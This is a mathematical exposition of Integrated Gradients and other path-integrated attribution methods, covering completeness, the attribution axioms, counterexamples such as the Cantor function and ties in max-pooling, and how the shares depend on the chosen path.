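# Completeness and endpoint identities for path-integrated attribution methods

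## Attributing a prediction by integrating gradients from a baseline

A path-integrated attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the input features. The method integrates the model's gradient along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the input under study. Each feature receives the part of the total that comes from changes in that feature along the path. These parts sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path, a property called completeness. The best-known such method, Integrated Gradients (IG), uses a straight path. Researchers apply it to image classifiers, language models and networks that screen molecules as potential drugs.

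### What a gradient measures, and where it misleads

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature. The features of an image are its pixel intensities, and those of a text are usually the coordinates of its embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline. Given a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x).

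Attribution is easy for a linear model F(x) = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ. Moving feature i from x′ᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) regardless of the other features, and these products add up to the total change in output. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the closest substitute is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each partial derivative gives the rate at which the output changes as feature i alone changes. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, so obtaining them takes little extra work. But a derivative describes the function only near one point, and the baseline is usually not close to the input.

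*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) illustrates the problem using a firm that buys goods abroad. The firm's spending is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The price term, for example, applies the final amount and exchange rate to the whole price increase, although the firm faced those values only at the end.

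A gradient can also be far too small. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, the function that returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function F(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only one feature can be credited with the rise. But the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so using the gradient at the input as the attribution gives the feature no credit.

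This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took thirty random photographs, scaled the pixel intensities of each from zero up to their actual values, and tracked the score that an image classifier gave to its top label. The score flattened for every photograph, and for most it did so by the time the intensity reached a fifth of its full value. The scores before the final softmax layer, which turns them into probabilities, also flattened, so the softmax cannot be the whole explanation. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions left the label unchanged and raised the score slightly, to 0.9966.

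### The integral along a path

The remedy is to collect derivatives over the whole journey from baseline to input. A path is a continuous, piecewise smooth curve γ(t) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. It is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define the path method for γ as the attribution whose i-th share is

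Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to feature i at the current point on the path, and the second is the rate at which feature i changes there. A feature accumulates no attribution while its value is constant or while the output is insensitive to it. The derivative only has to exist at almost every point of the path, so a path may cross the kink of a ReLU.

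IG is the path method for the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each coordinate then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A feature's share is its displacement times its average derivative over the line. For the saturated network above, the point at time t is 2t, and the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The displacement is 2, so the share is 1, which is the entire rise. For the importing firm, the same formula attributes about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

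For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrating the gradients divides this increase between x₁ and x₂.

1. The partial derivatives are ∂F/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ and ∂F/∂x₂ = x₁².
2. The straight line is γ(t) = (t, t), and both coordinates move at speed 1.
3. Along this line the derivatives are 2t² and t².
4. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives shares of 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂.

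The shares sum to 1. Using only the gradient at the input, (2, 1), would give the features a total credit of 3, and using only the gradient at the baseline, (0, 0), would give them a total of 0. Another path between the same two points would generally split the 1 differently.

A different baseline would also change the shares. From (1, 0) to (1, 1) the output still goes from 0 to 1, but x₁ doesn't change, so the shares are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that both answers are valid because they belong to different comparisons. The same reasoning applies to a case in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), where F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and the input is (0, 0). The gradient there is zero, and IG can return zeros too. If the whole line from the baseline to the input lies in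 the flat region, the output is the same at both ends and there is no change to divide. These zeros don't mean that the features have no influence elsewhere, since the output rises once x₁ + x₂ passes 2.

Attributions are measured relative to the baseline, so the baseline should represent the absence of the features the model detects. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image for an object classifier or the all-zero embedding for text. Both have drawbacks. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is a problem when the image shows a blackbird. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. The paper's model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so the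 mask already represents missing information at a position. Models trained only to predict the next token have no baseline that was trained for this role.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise users to check that the shares add up to the change in output. In their 2016 language-model experiment, the network gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after the words "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was only −0.0009, and it was negative even though "more" often comes before "than". IG instead gave "more" a share of 0.6609, and the shares of all four words summed to 0.5322. The small excess over 0.5307 has to be numerical error, since exact shares could not sum to more than the probability.

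When the sum uses a zero baseline and a single point, at the input, it reduces to the gradient times the input. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered this shortcut under the name attribution patching. The longer sum can be worth the extra computation. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose the tokens for steering a model's behaviour, compares IG with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input. IG gave the most reliable attributions on both language models and vision-language models.

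### From cost sharing to neural networks

The formula is decades older than its use on networks. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. They extended the Shapley value to such games. In a finite game, this value assigns each player the average of what that player adds over all possible orders of arrival. The survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988) dates the theory's application to costs to 1978, when Billera, Heath and Raanan used it to set telephone rates. The survey credits two 1982 papers with restating the axioms in terms of differentiable cost functions.

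The step from a game to an integral is clearest when goods come in whole units. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) describes a rule that treats each unit of each good as a separate player, computes the Shapley values, and charges every customer the sum for the units she consumes. When the units are very small and very numerous, a random order of arrival brings in all the goods at nearly the same pace, so the units that have already arrived are always close to t·x, a scaled-down copy of the full demand x. The next unit of good i adds the derivative of the cost at t·x, and averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives the IG formula with baseline zero. Sun and Sundararajan make the argument with random walks on an ever finer grid, which concentrate on the diagonal.

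Sun and Sundararajan also extended the method beyond economics. They allowed any starting point and any function, including functions that decrease, so that negative shares became meaningful. They used the name completeness for the requirement that the shares add up to the function's total change. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* applied the integral to deep networks in 2016 and presented the sum as an additivity property, useful for checking that the method gives the features neither too much credit nor too little. The 2017 paper justified the method with axioms instead. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that when an explanation looked wrong, they could think of no experiment that could distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the model or an effect of the unnatural inputs the test had produced.

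### The axioms

Six requirements recur in the literature on these methods:

- Completeness: the shares sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity(a): if input and baseline differ in one feature only, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that feature gets a nonzero share.
- Dummy, or sensitivity(b): a feature on which F does not depend gets a share of zero.
- Linearity: the shares for aF + bG are a times the shares for F plus b times the shares for G.
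- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same shares.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal shares.

IG satisfies all six axioms, and completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It is harder to show that the axioms single out IG, or even path methods as a class, and Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the 2017 argument.

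They also corrected a smaller claim in that paper, that completeness implies sensitivity(a). The implication holds on monotone paths, because if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, the others stay fixed and that feature receives the whole change in output. It can fail on a path that doubles back. One example uses F = x₁²·x₂ again, with baseline (0, 1), input (1, 1) and a path that runs straight from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then to (1, 0), then to (1, 1). The output stays at 0 on the first two segments and rises to 1 on the third, where only x₂ changes. The attributions are therefore 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They sum correctly, but x₁ receives nothing even though it is the only feature that differs between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey still list the implication without restricting it to monotone paths.

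Every path method satisfies the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to a feature the function never uses, because the derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere. The axiom limits the explanation to the function as written. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps completeness but drops this axiom, so a feature that F never uses can receive a share if it is a cause of one that F does use. For example, education could receive a share of a credit score that depends only on income, because education affects income. Someone asking about the applicant might want that attribution, though someone debugging the model probably would not.

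Completeness has several names. It is called efficiency in game theory, budget balance in cost sharing, summation-to-delta in work on DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference through a network, and local accuracy in SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, treat the machine learning names as labels for one additivity requirement. Local accuracy adds a constant to the shares, and it agrees with completeness when that constant is F(x′). They also object to calling the requirement desirable without saying for whom. It suits linear models with independent features, where each share is the effect of one feature alone. With x₁²·x₂, neither feature can raise the output from 0 while the other stays at 0, but completeness still requires their shares to sum to 1.

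## Completeness: why the attributions sum to the change in output

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a function's derivative over an interval equals the function's change over that interval. Along a path from baseline to input, the model's output depends only on the time t. Its derivative with respect to t is a sum with one term per feature, and each feature's attribution is the integral of its term, so the attributions sum to the change in output. The proof makes assumptions that ReLU networks don't fully satisfy, and it fails for some simple functions.

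### The proof

Suppose F is continuously differentiable, meaning its partial derivatives exist and are continuous everywhere. Let γ be a smooth path from x′ to x, and write g(t) = F(γ(t)) for the output at time t, so g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).

1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate g′(t) = Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt).
2. The i-th share is the integral of the i-th term in this sum. A sum of integrals equals the integral of the sum, so the shares add up to ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt.
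3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral equals g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

For F = x₁²·x₂ and the diagonal γ(t) = (t, t), the output at time t is t³. The terms for the two features are 2t² and t², which add up to 3t², the derivative of t³. Integrating 3t² from 0 to 1 gives 1.

The chain rule requires F to be differentiable at γ(t), meaning that one linear function approximates F in every direction around that point. Partial derivatives alone don't guarantee this. For example, the function F = x₁²·x₂/(x₁² + x₂²), with F(0, 0) = 0, is zero on both axes, so both its partial derivatives at the origin are 0. But F equals t/2 at the point (t, t), so it rises along the diagonal at the rate 1/2, not the 0 that the chain rule would give. Completeness still holds if the path meets such a point at only one value of t, because a single value contributes nothing to the integral.

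We can exchange the sum and the integral as long as there are finitely many features and each integral is finite. The fundamental theorem requires g to be the integral of its derivative, which is true if g′ is continuous. If the path has corners, the argument applies to each smooth piece, and the intermediate outputs cancel when the pieces are added. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the path need not be monotone.

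### Why there has to be a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that no method can divide the output F(x) itself among the features for every model and also satisfy the dummy axiom. For example, a model that always returns 5 depends on none of its features, so every share must be zero and the shares cannot sum to 5. Dividing the difference F(x) − F(x′) from a baseline x′ avoids this contradiction, because the output is 5 at both x and x′ and the shares only have to sum to 0.

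If a method uses only gradients, its attributions cannot always sum to the output itself. The models F and F + 5 have the same gradient everywhere, so the method gives them the same attributions, which cannot sum to both F(x) and F(x) + 5. Sundararajan and colleagues instead justify the baseline by how people assign blame. Someone who blames an outcome on a cause implicitly compares the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

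Given a baseline, completeness and the dummy axiom determine the attributions for any model F that depends on only one feature, j. The dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, so by completeness feature j must get the whole change in output.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that completeness contradicts a natural local version of the dummy axiom, which gives a feature zero attribution whenever small changes to it near the input have no effect. Consider a function of two features that is 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, with x₁ negative at the baseline and well above zero at the input. Neither feature has any effect near the input, so both would get zero, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. The same conflict arises without a jump in the saturated network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The network is flat around the input, but completeness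 requires its one feature to get an attribution of 1. A user who wants to know how a small change in a feature would affect the output therefore needs the gradient at the input, not a complete attribution.

### A continuous function that rises with zero derivative

Real networks often violate the assumption that F is continuously differentiable, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore state completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". They define this in a footnote to mean that F is continuous and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous form a set of measure zero. A set on the number line has measure zero if intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. According to the footnote, networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition.

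The condition admits these networks, but it is too weak for the theorem. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the Cantor function as a counterexample. This function equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1. It equals 1/4 on the middle third of the left remaining interval and 3/4 on the middle third of the right one, and the construction continues in the same way on the intervals that remain. After k rounds these intervals have a total length of (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. The result is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing.

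The Cantor function is constant on each interval removed in constructing the Cantor set, so its derivative there is 0. These intervals have total length 1. The function rises only on the Cantor set, which has measure zero and therefore contributes nothing to the integral. If a model computed this function of one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, the feature's IG share would be 0 even though the output rose by 1. The completeness residual, which is the sum of the shares minus the change in output, would be −1.

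Reading the footnote as requiring the derivative to exist at every point doesn't solve the problem, because that would exclude the ReLU as well as the Cantor function.

No finite ReLU network computes the Cantor function, because such a network has only finitely many linear pieces. But a network can compute the version that stops after ten rounds and connects the flat parts with straight ramps. The ramps have a slope of about 58 and cover 1.7% of the interval. Completeness holds exactly for this network, although a program that samples a few dozen points could miss most of the ramps and return a total far from 1. Each further round increases the slope by half, and the theorem fails only in the limit, where the slopes are unbounded.

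A bound on the slope therefore excludes the Cantor function. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that moving the input by any distance d changes the output by at most K·d. The ReLU and the maximum of two numbers are both Lipschitz with K = 1.

### A path that runs along a kink

A Lipschitz bound still doesn't guarantee that the shares are well defined. Let F = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Image classifiers compute this kind of function in max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. On the straight line, the output at time t is t, so g is smooth and rises by 1. But at each point (t, t), increasing x₁ raises the maximum at rate 1, while decreasing x₁ leaves it unchanged, so ∂F/∂x₁ does not exist there. By symmetry, neither does ∂F/∂x₂. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom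 and Razaviyayn, 2025) uses this example to show that IG can be undefined.

By Rademacher's theorem, every Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space. The maximum, for example, is non-differentiable only on the line x₁ = x₂, which has zero area in the plane. But as Lerma and Lucas point out, the theorem does not guarantee that a function is differentiable almost everywhere along a particular path. Here the whole path lies on the line x₁ = x₂, so the maximum is not differentiable at any point on it.

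One could replace the missing gradient with a subgradient. The gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, and the subgradients on the diagonal are the weighted averages of the two, (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1. Both coordinates move at speed 1, so the shares are λ and 1 − λ. They sum to the correct total, 1, for every λ, but the integral does not determine λ. One could choose λ = 1/2 by symmetry, because the two features play the same role, but shares of 0.9 and 0.1 also satisfy completeness.

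Nearby inputs don't determine which λ to choose. For the input (1, 0.99), x₁ is the larger feature along the whole line from (0, 0), so it gets the entire change and x₂ gets nothing. For (0.99, 1), x₂ gets the entire change. The shares therefore jump as the input crosses the diagonal, and no choice of λ would make them continuous.

Such ties can easily occur in practice. If two pixels have the same brightness in the image and are both black in the baseline, they stay equal at every point on the straight line. In a patch of uniform sky, each filter of a convolutional network gives the same response at neighbouring positions along the whole path. A max-pooling layer then compares equal values, and the credit for the pooled value can go to either position.

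### Jumps and decision trees

When the model is discontinuous, even the total can be wrong. Let F(x) be 0 for x below 1/2 and 1 for x at or above 1/2. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at 1/2, where it doesn't exist, so with baseline 0 and input 1, IG attributes 0 to the feature. The residual is −1, as with the Cantor function, but here the whole rise happens at one point.

Decision trees have this problem for every input. A tree compares individual features with thresholds and returns a constant for each combination of results, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists. IG therefore attributes zero to every feature. The same is true for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees.

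One possible repair is to credit each jump to the feature that crossed its threshold. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1/2, and 0 otherwise. On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features cross their thresholds at the same point, so the repair would need another rule to divide the credit.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid derivatives. They start with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose each feature's share for these functions, and extend the choice to other models by linearity. A tree is a weighted sum of finitely many such functions, so the construction works for trees and forests, but they do not require completeness. In their introductory two-feature version, the share of x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ ranges from 0 to 1. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), this gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, a total of 5/6 rather than 1.

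Neural networks can have jumps too. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and its output can jump when a slight change in an embedding alters the selection. The integral of the gradient leaves out the part of the change in output that comes from such jumps.

### Why the total is still correct for ReLU networks

Many current models don't need a weaker version of the theorem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* lists the activation functions of the image classifiers in its experiments:

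| Model | Activation | Does the original proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, DeiT3 | GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | Yes |
| EVA-02, EfficientNet | SiLU, also smooth | Yes |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU stages and smooth attention blocks | Not directly |
| ResNet101 | ReLU, so the network is piecewise linear | Not directly |

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, so networks with kinks are mostly older designs or ones built for small devices.

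The Lipschitz bound restores the last step of the proof for these networks. Affine layers and ReLUs are Lipschitz, and so are their compositions, so the network's output along a smooth path is a Lipschitz function g of time. Every Lipschitz function on an interval is absolutely continuous, which is the exact condition for the change in a function to equal the integral of its derivative. Continuity alone is not sufficient, since the Cantor function is continuous but fails this condition.

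The chain rule still requires F to be differentiable at almost every moment of the path. Lerma and Lucas explicitly assume this and prove completeness for every Lipschitz function that satisfies the assumption. A line that only crosses kinks usually satisfies it, because each crossing takes up a single moment. A path along the diagonal of max(x₁, x₂) doesn't, so their theorem doesn't cover the ties described above.

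Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, prove completeness of integrated gradients (IG) for a class of functions that includes ReLU networks with max pooling. These functions are continuous and switch between finitely many smooth formulas, where both the formulas and the conditions for switching use only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. In place of the function's gradient, Bolte and Pauwels use the gradient of whichever formula the program uses at each point. They prove that the integral of this gradient along any line segment equals the change in output between its endpoints.

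This holds because a program of this kind switches formulas only finitely often along a segment. Between switches, the output follows one smooth formula, so the ordinary proof applies. The output is continuous, so it doesn't jump at the switches, and the changes between them add up to the total change. On the diagonal of max(x₁, x₂), the program might use the formula x₂ throughout, which has gradient (0, 1) and gives attributions that sum to 1. The formula x₁ would give the same sum because the two formulas are equal along the diagonal and so change at the same rate there.

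Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, had already extended the chain rule to curved paths. A conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each point, in such a way that the integral around every closed loop is zero whichever vectors one picks. For a function F with such a field, they prove that at almost every moment of an absolutely continuous path,

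d/dt F(γ(t)) = ⟨v, γ′(t)⟩ for every v in the set at γ(t),

where the brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. The subgradients (λ, 1 − λ) are an example, since each of them gives the rate 1 on the diagonal. Different vectors at the same point can divide this rate differently among the features, but they cannot change it.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

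Software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) prove that the computed gradient is always the gradient of a formula in use, as the completeness theorem requires. Attributions computed from these gradients therefore sum to the change in output, apart from the numerical error of replacing the integral with a finite sum.

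The individual attributions can still depend on how the function is coded. In the paper's experiment, TensorFlow returned 0 as the derivative of ReLU(t) at t = 0, 1 for the same function written as ReLU(−t) + t, and 1/2 for the average of the two versions. Similarly, if the maximum of x₁ and x₂ is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, its computed gradient on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ is (0, 1), and IG attributes the whole change to x₂. If it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, IG attributes the whole change to x₁. IG satisfies implementation invariance when the gradient exists along the path, but the maximum has no gradient on the diagonal.

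The dummy axiom can fail as well. Subtracting relu(t) from relu(−t) + t gives a program that always outputs 0, yet its computed derivative at t = 0 is 1. If t is x₁ − x₂, the computed gradient on the diagonal is (1, −1), so the shares between (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 and −1, even though the function depends on neither feature. The shares sum to 0, as completeness requires, so checking only the total would not reveal the error.

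Bolte and Pauwels show that such artificial derivatives rarely matter in training, because stochastic gradient descent from a random starting point will, with probability one, avoid the false stationary points they create. This result doesn't carry over to attribution, because users choose the baseline and path deliberately, and a uniform baseline makes exact ties more likely.

### Replacing the kinks with smooth curves

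Lundstrom and Razaviyayn approach the problem by approximation. They consider feed-forward networks that combine ReLUs with analytic layers, meaning layers whose functions have convergent Taylor series around every point. Max functions are included, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. They then replace every ReLU with the softplus function

s_α(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz))/α,

a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as α grows. The resulting network F_α satisfies the assumptions of the original proof, so its shares sum exactly to its own change in output.

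Their theorem identifies an open region that covers the input space except for a set of measure zero. Near each point of this region, the original network equals an analytic function, and the gradient of F_α converges to the gradient of F. If almost all of the straight line lies in this region, the IG shares of F_α converge to those of F. This is because the slope of a softplus never exceeds 1, so the gradients stay bounded and the limit can be moved inside the integral. Since the outputs also converge, completeness for F follows from completeness for F_α.

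The condition on the line excludes the diagonal of max(x₁, x₂) because the shares there depend on which smooth approximation is used. The softplus has slope 1/2 at zero for every α, so the smoothed maximum gives each feature a share of 1/2. The function ln(1 + 3·exp(αz))/α also approaches the ReLU as α grows, but its slope at zero is 3/4, so x₁ gets 3/4 and x₂ gets 1/4.

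## Path independence: the total is fixed by the endpoints, the shares are not

Completeness holds on every path, so all path methods divide the same total among the features, but generally in different shares. For F = x₁²·x₂, one path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the whole increase to x₁ and another gives it all to x₂. A path that loops can give −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The shares are the same on every path only if the features don't interact, meaning that the effect of changing one feature never depends on the values of the others.

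The phrase "path independence" can refer to the total or to the shares, and papers don't always specify which. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend IG to attribute a prediction to a signal's frequencies instead of its time points. Their abstract lists path independence among the method's guarantees, but their derivation establishes it only for the total. They also suggest replacing the straight line with other paths to make the attributions less sensitive to noise, which could only help if the shares depend on the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Causal Integrated Gradients* change the path to change the shares, and both remain complete.

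### Splitting the differential

A small displacement (dx₁, dx₂) changes the output, to first order, by

dF = (∂F/∂x₁) dx₁ + (∂F/∂x₂) dx₂

This expression is the differential of F. Adding up dF along a path gives the total change in output, and adding up only the first term gives x₁'s share. Lerma and Lucas split the integral this way and note that the resulting shares are "highly dependent on the path".

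By completeness, the attributions along any path from the baseline x′ to a point p sum to F(p) − F(x′). If the share of x₁ were also path-independent, its value on reaching p would be a function S₁(p). Moving x₂ alone adds nothing to this share, so S₁ would depend only on x₁. Moving x₁ alone adds to it at the rate ∂F/∂x₁, so this derivative would also depend only on x₁. But for F = x₁²x₂ the derivative is 2x₁x₂, which depends on x₂, so no such function exists and the share of x₁ depends on the path.

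The paths (t, tᵏ) show how much the shares can vary. For any k > 0, this path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the shares are

- x₁: ∫₀¹ 2t·tᵏ dt = 2/(k + 2)
- x₂: ∫₀¹ t²·k·tᵏ⁻¹ dt = k/(k + 2)

The shares sum to 1 for every k. When k is large, x₂ stays near 0 until x₁ has almost reached 1, so the path is close to the axis-parallel route that moves x₁ first and x₂ second. When k is near 0, the path is close to the route that moves x₂ first and x₁ second.

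| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| (t, √t) | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Straight line, (t, t) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (t, t²) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (t, t⁸) | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |

On the last route, x₂ gets all of the attribution because the output changes only while x₂ moves. Averaging the two axis-parallel routes gives 1/2 to each feature, which is the Shapley value for this example.

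The choice of path can also change which feature appears more important. In *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, Cheng (2026) applies path methods to the difference between two items' scores, so one item serves as the baseline for the other. Suppose the score is x₁·x₂ and the path runs from the baseline item (1, 2), which scores 2, to the item (3, 5), which scores 15. Cheng's formulas attribute 4 of the 13-point difference to x₁ and 9 to x₂ if x₁ changes first, but 10 to x₁ and 3 to x₂ if x₂ changes first. The straight line gives 7 to x₁ and 6 to x₂.

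### The mixed derivative between two paths

Suppose F has continuous second derivatives, and take two paths between the same endpoints along which both features increase. Plot x₁ horizontally and x₂ vertically, and suppose that one path stays above the other, with heights u(x₁) and l(x₁). The difference between their shares for x₁ is

A₁(upper) − A₁(lower) = ∫ [∂F/∂x₁(x₁, u(x₁)) − ∂F/∂x₁(x₁, l(x₁))] dx₁

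The bracket is the change in ∂F/∂x₁ as x₂ rises from the lower path to the upper one. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that change is the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over x₂. Therefore

A₁(upper) − A₁(lower) = ∬ (∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂) dx₁ dx₂

where the double integral covers the region between the paths. The share of x₂ differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, because both pairs of shares have the same sum. Green's theorem, which converts an integral around a closed curve into an integral over its interior, extends the formula to paths that cross or double back, as long as one counts areas with the appropriate sign.

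For F = x₁²·x₂, the mixed derivative is 2x₁. Its integral over the unit square is 1, which is the difference in x₁'s share between the two axis-parallel routes. Its integral over the triangle below the diagonal is 2/3, so x₁'s share is larger by 2/3 on the straight line than on the route that moves x₁ first. For x₁·x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the shares are areas. Lerma and Lucas show that x₁ gets the area under the path and x₂ gets the area above it.

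Comparing the two axis-parallel routes doesn't require any derivatives. The integral over the whole rectangle equals

F(x₁, x₂) − F(x₁, x₂′) − F(x₁′, x₂) + F(x₁′, x₂′)

so four evaluations of the model are enough. But even if these two routes agree, other paths may not. For example, F = x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is 0 at all four corners of the unit square, and both routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give each feature 0. The straight line gives −1/6 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂. Here the mixed derivative is 1 − 2x₁, which is positive on the left half of the square and negative on the right half, so it cancels over the whole square but not over the part below the diagonal.

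ReLU networks need more care because they are piecewise linear, so their mixed derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG attributes the whole change to x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line. Moving x₂ first gives the same result, but moving x₁ first attributes everything to x₂. The interaction is concentrated on the line x₁ = x₂, where ∂F/∂x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 as x₂ rises past x₁. Second derivatives computed at random points would almost certainly all be zero, and a user might wrongly conclude that the features don't interact.

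### More than two features

The general version uses differential forms. A 1-form assigns to each point a linear rule that turns a small displacement into a number. The simplest 1-form is dxᵢ, which returns the i-th coordinate of the displacement. The differential dF is also a 1-form, and so is each of its terms,

ωᵢ = (∂F/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

The share of feature i is the integral of ωᵢ along the path. A 1-form is exact if it is the differential of some function, and the integral of an exact 1-form depends only on the endpoints. dF is exact by definition, but ωᵢ usually isn't.

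Testing whether ωᵢ is exact requires 2-forms, which measure areas. The 2-form dxⱼ ∧ dxᵢ takes two small displacements, projects them onto the plane of coordinates j and i, and returns the signed area of the parallelogram they span there. Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so dxᵢ ∧ dxᵢ = 0. The exterior derivative, written d, turns a 1-form into a 2-form by differentiating its coefficients with respect to every coordinate. For ωᵢ the result is

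dωᵢ = Σⱼ (∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ) dxⱼ ∧ dxᵢ, summed over all j other than i

Stokes' theorem, the generalisation of Green's theorem, states that the integral of ωᵢ around a closed loop equals the integral of dωᵢ over a surface bounded by the loop. Cheng uses it to prove three results for functions with continuous second derivatives on an open box:

- If two paths with the same endpoints bound a surface, the difference between their shares for feature i is the integral of dωᵢ over that surface.
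- The share of feature i is path-independent for all endpoints exactly when ∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ is zero throughout the box for every other feature j.
- All the shares are path-independent exactly when F is additive, meaning F(x) = c + Φ₁(x₁) + … + Φₙ(xₙ).

The functions Φᵢ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone doesn't make the shares depend on the path. One feature's share can also be path-independent while others vary. For x₁²·x₂ + x₃, the share of x₃ is 1 on every path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and the path affects only how the remaining 1 is split between x₁ and x₂.

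These formulas also show why the total does not depend on the path. In the sum of all the dωᵢ, each pair of features appears twice, with the same mixed derivative but areas of opposite sign. These terms cancel, so any credit that a change of path adds to some features comes from the others.

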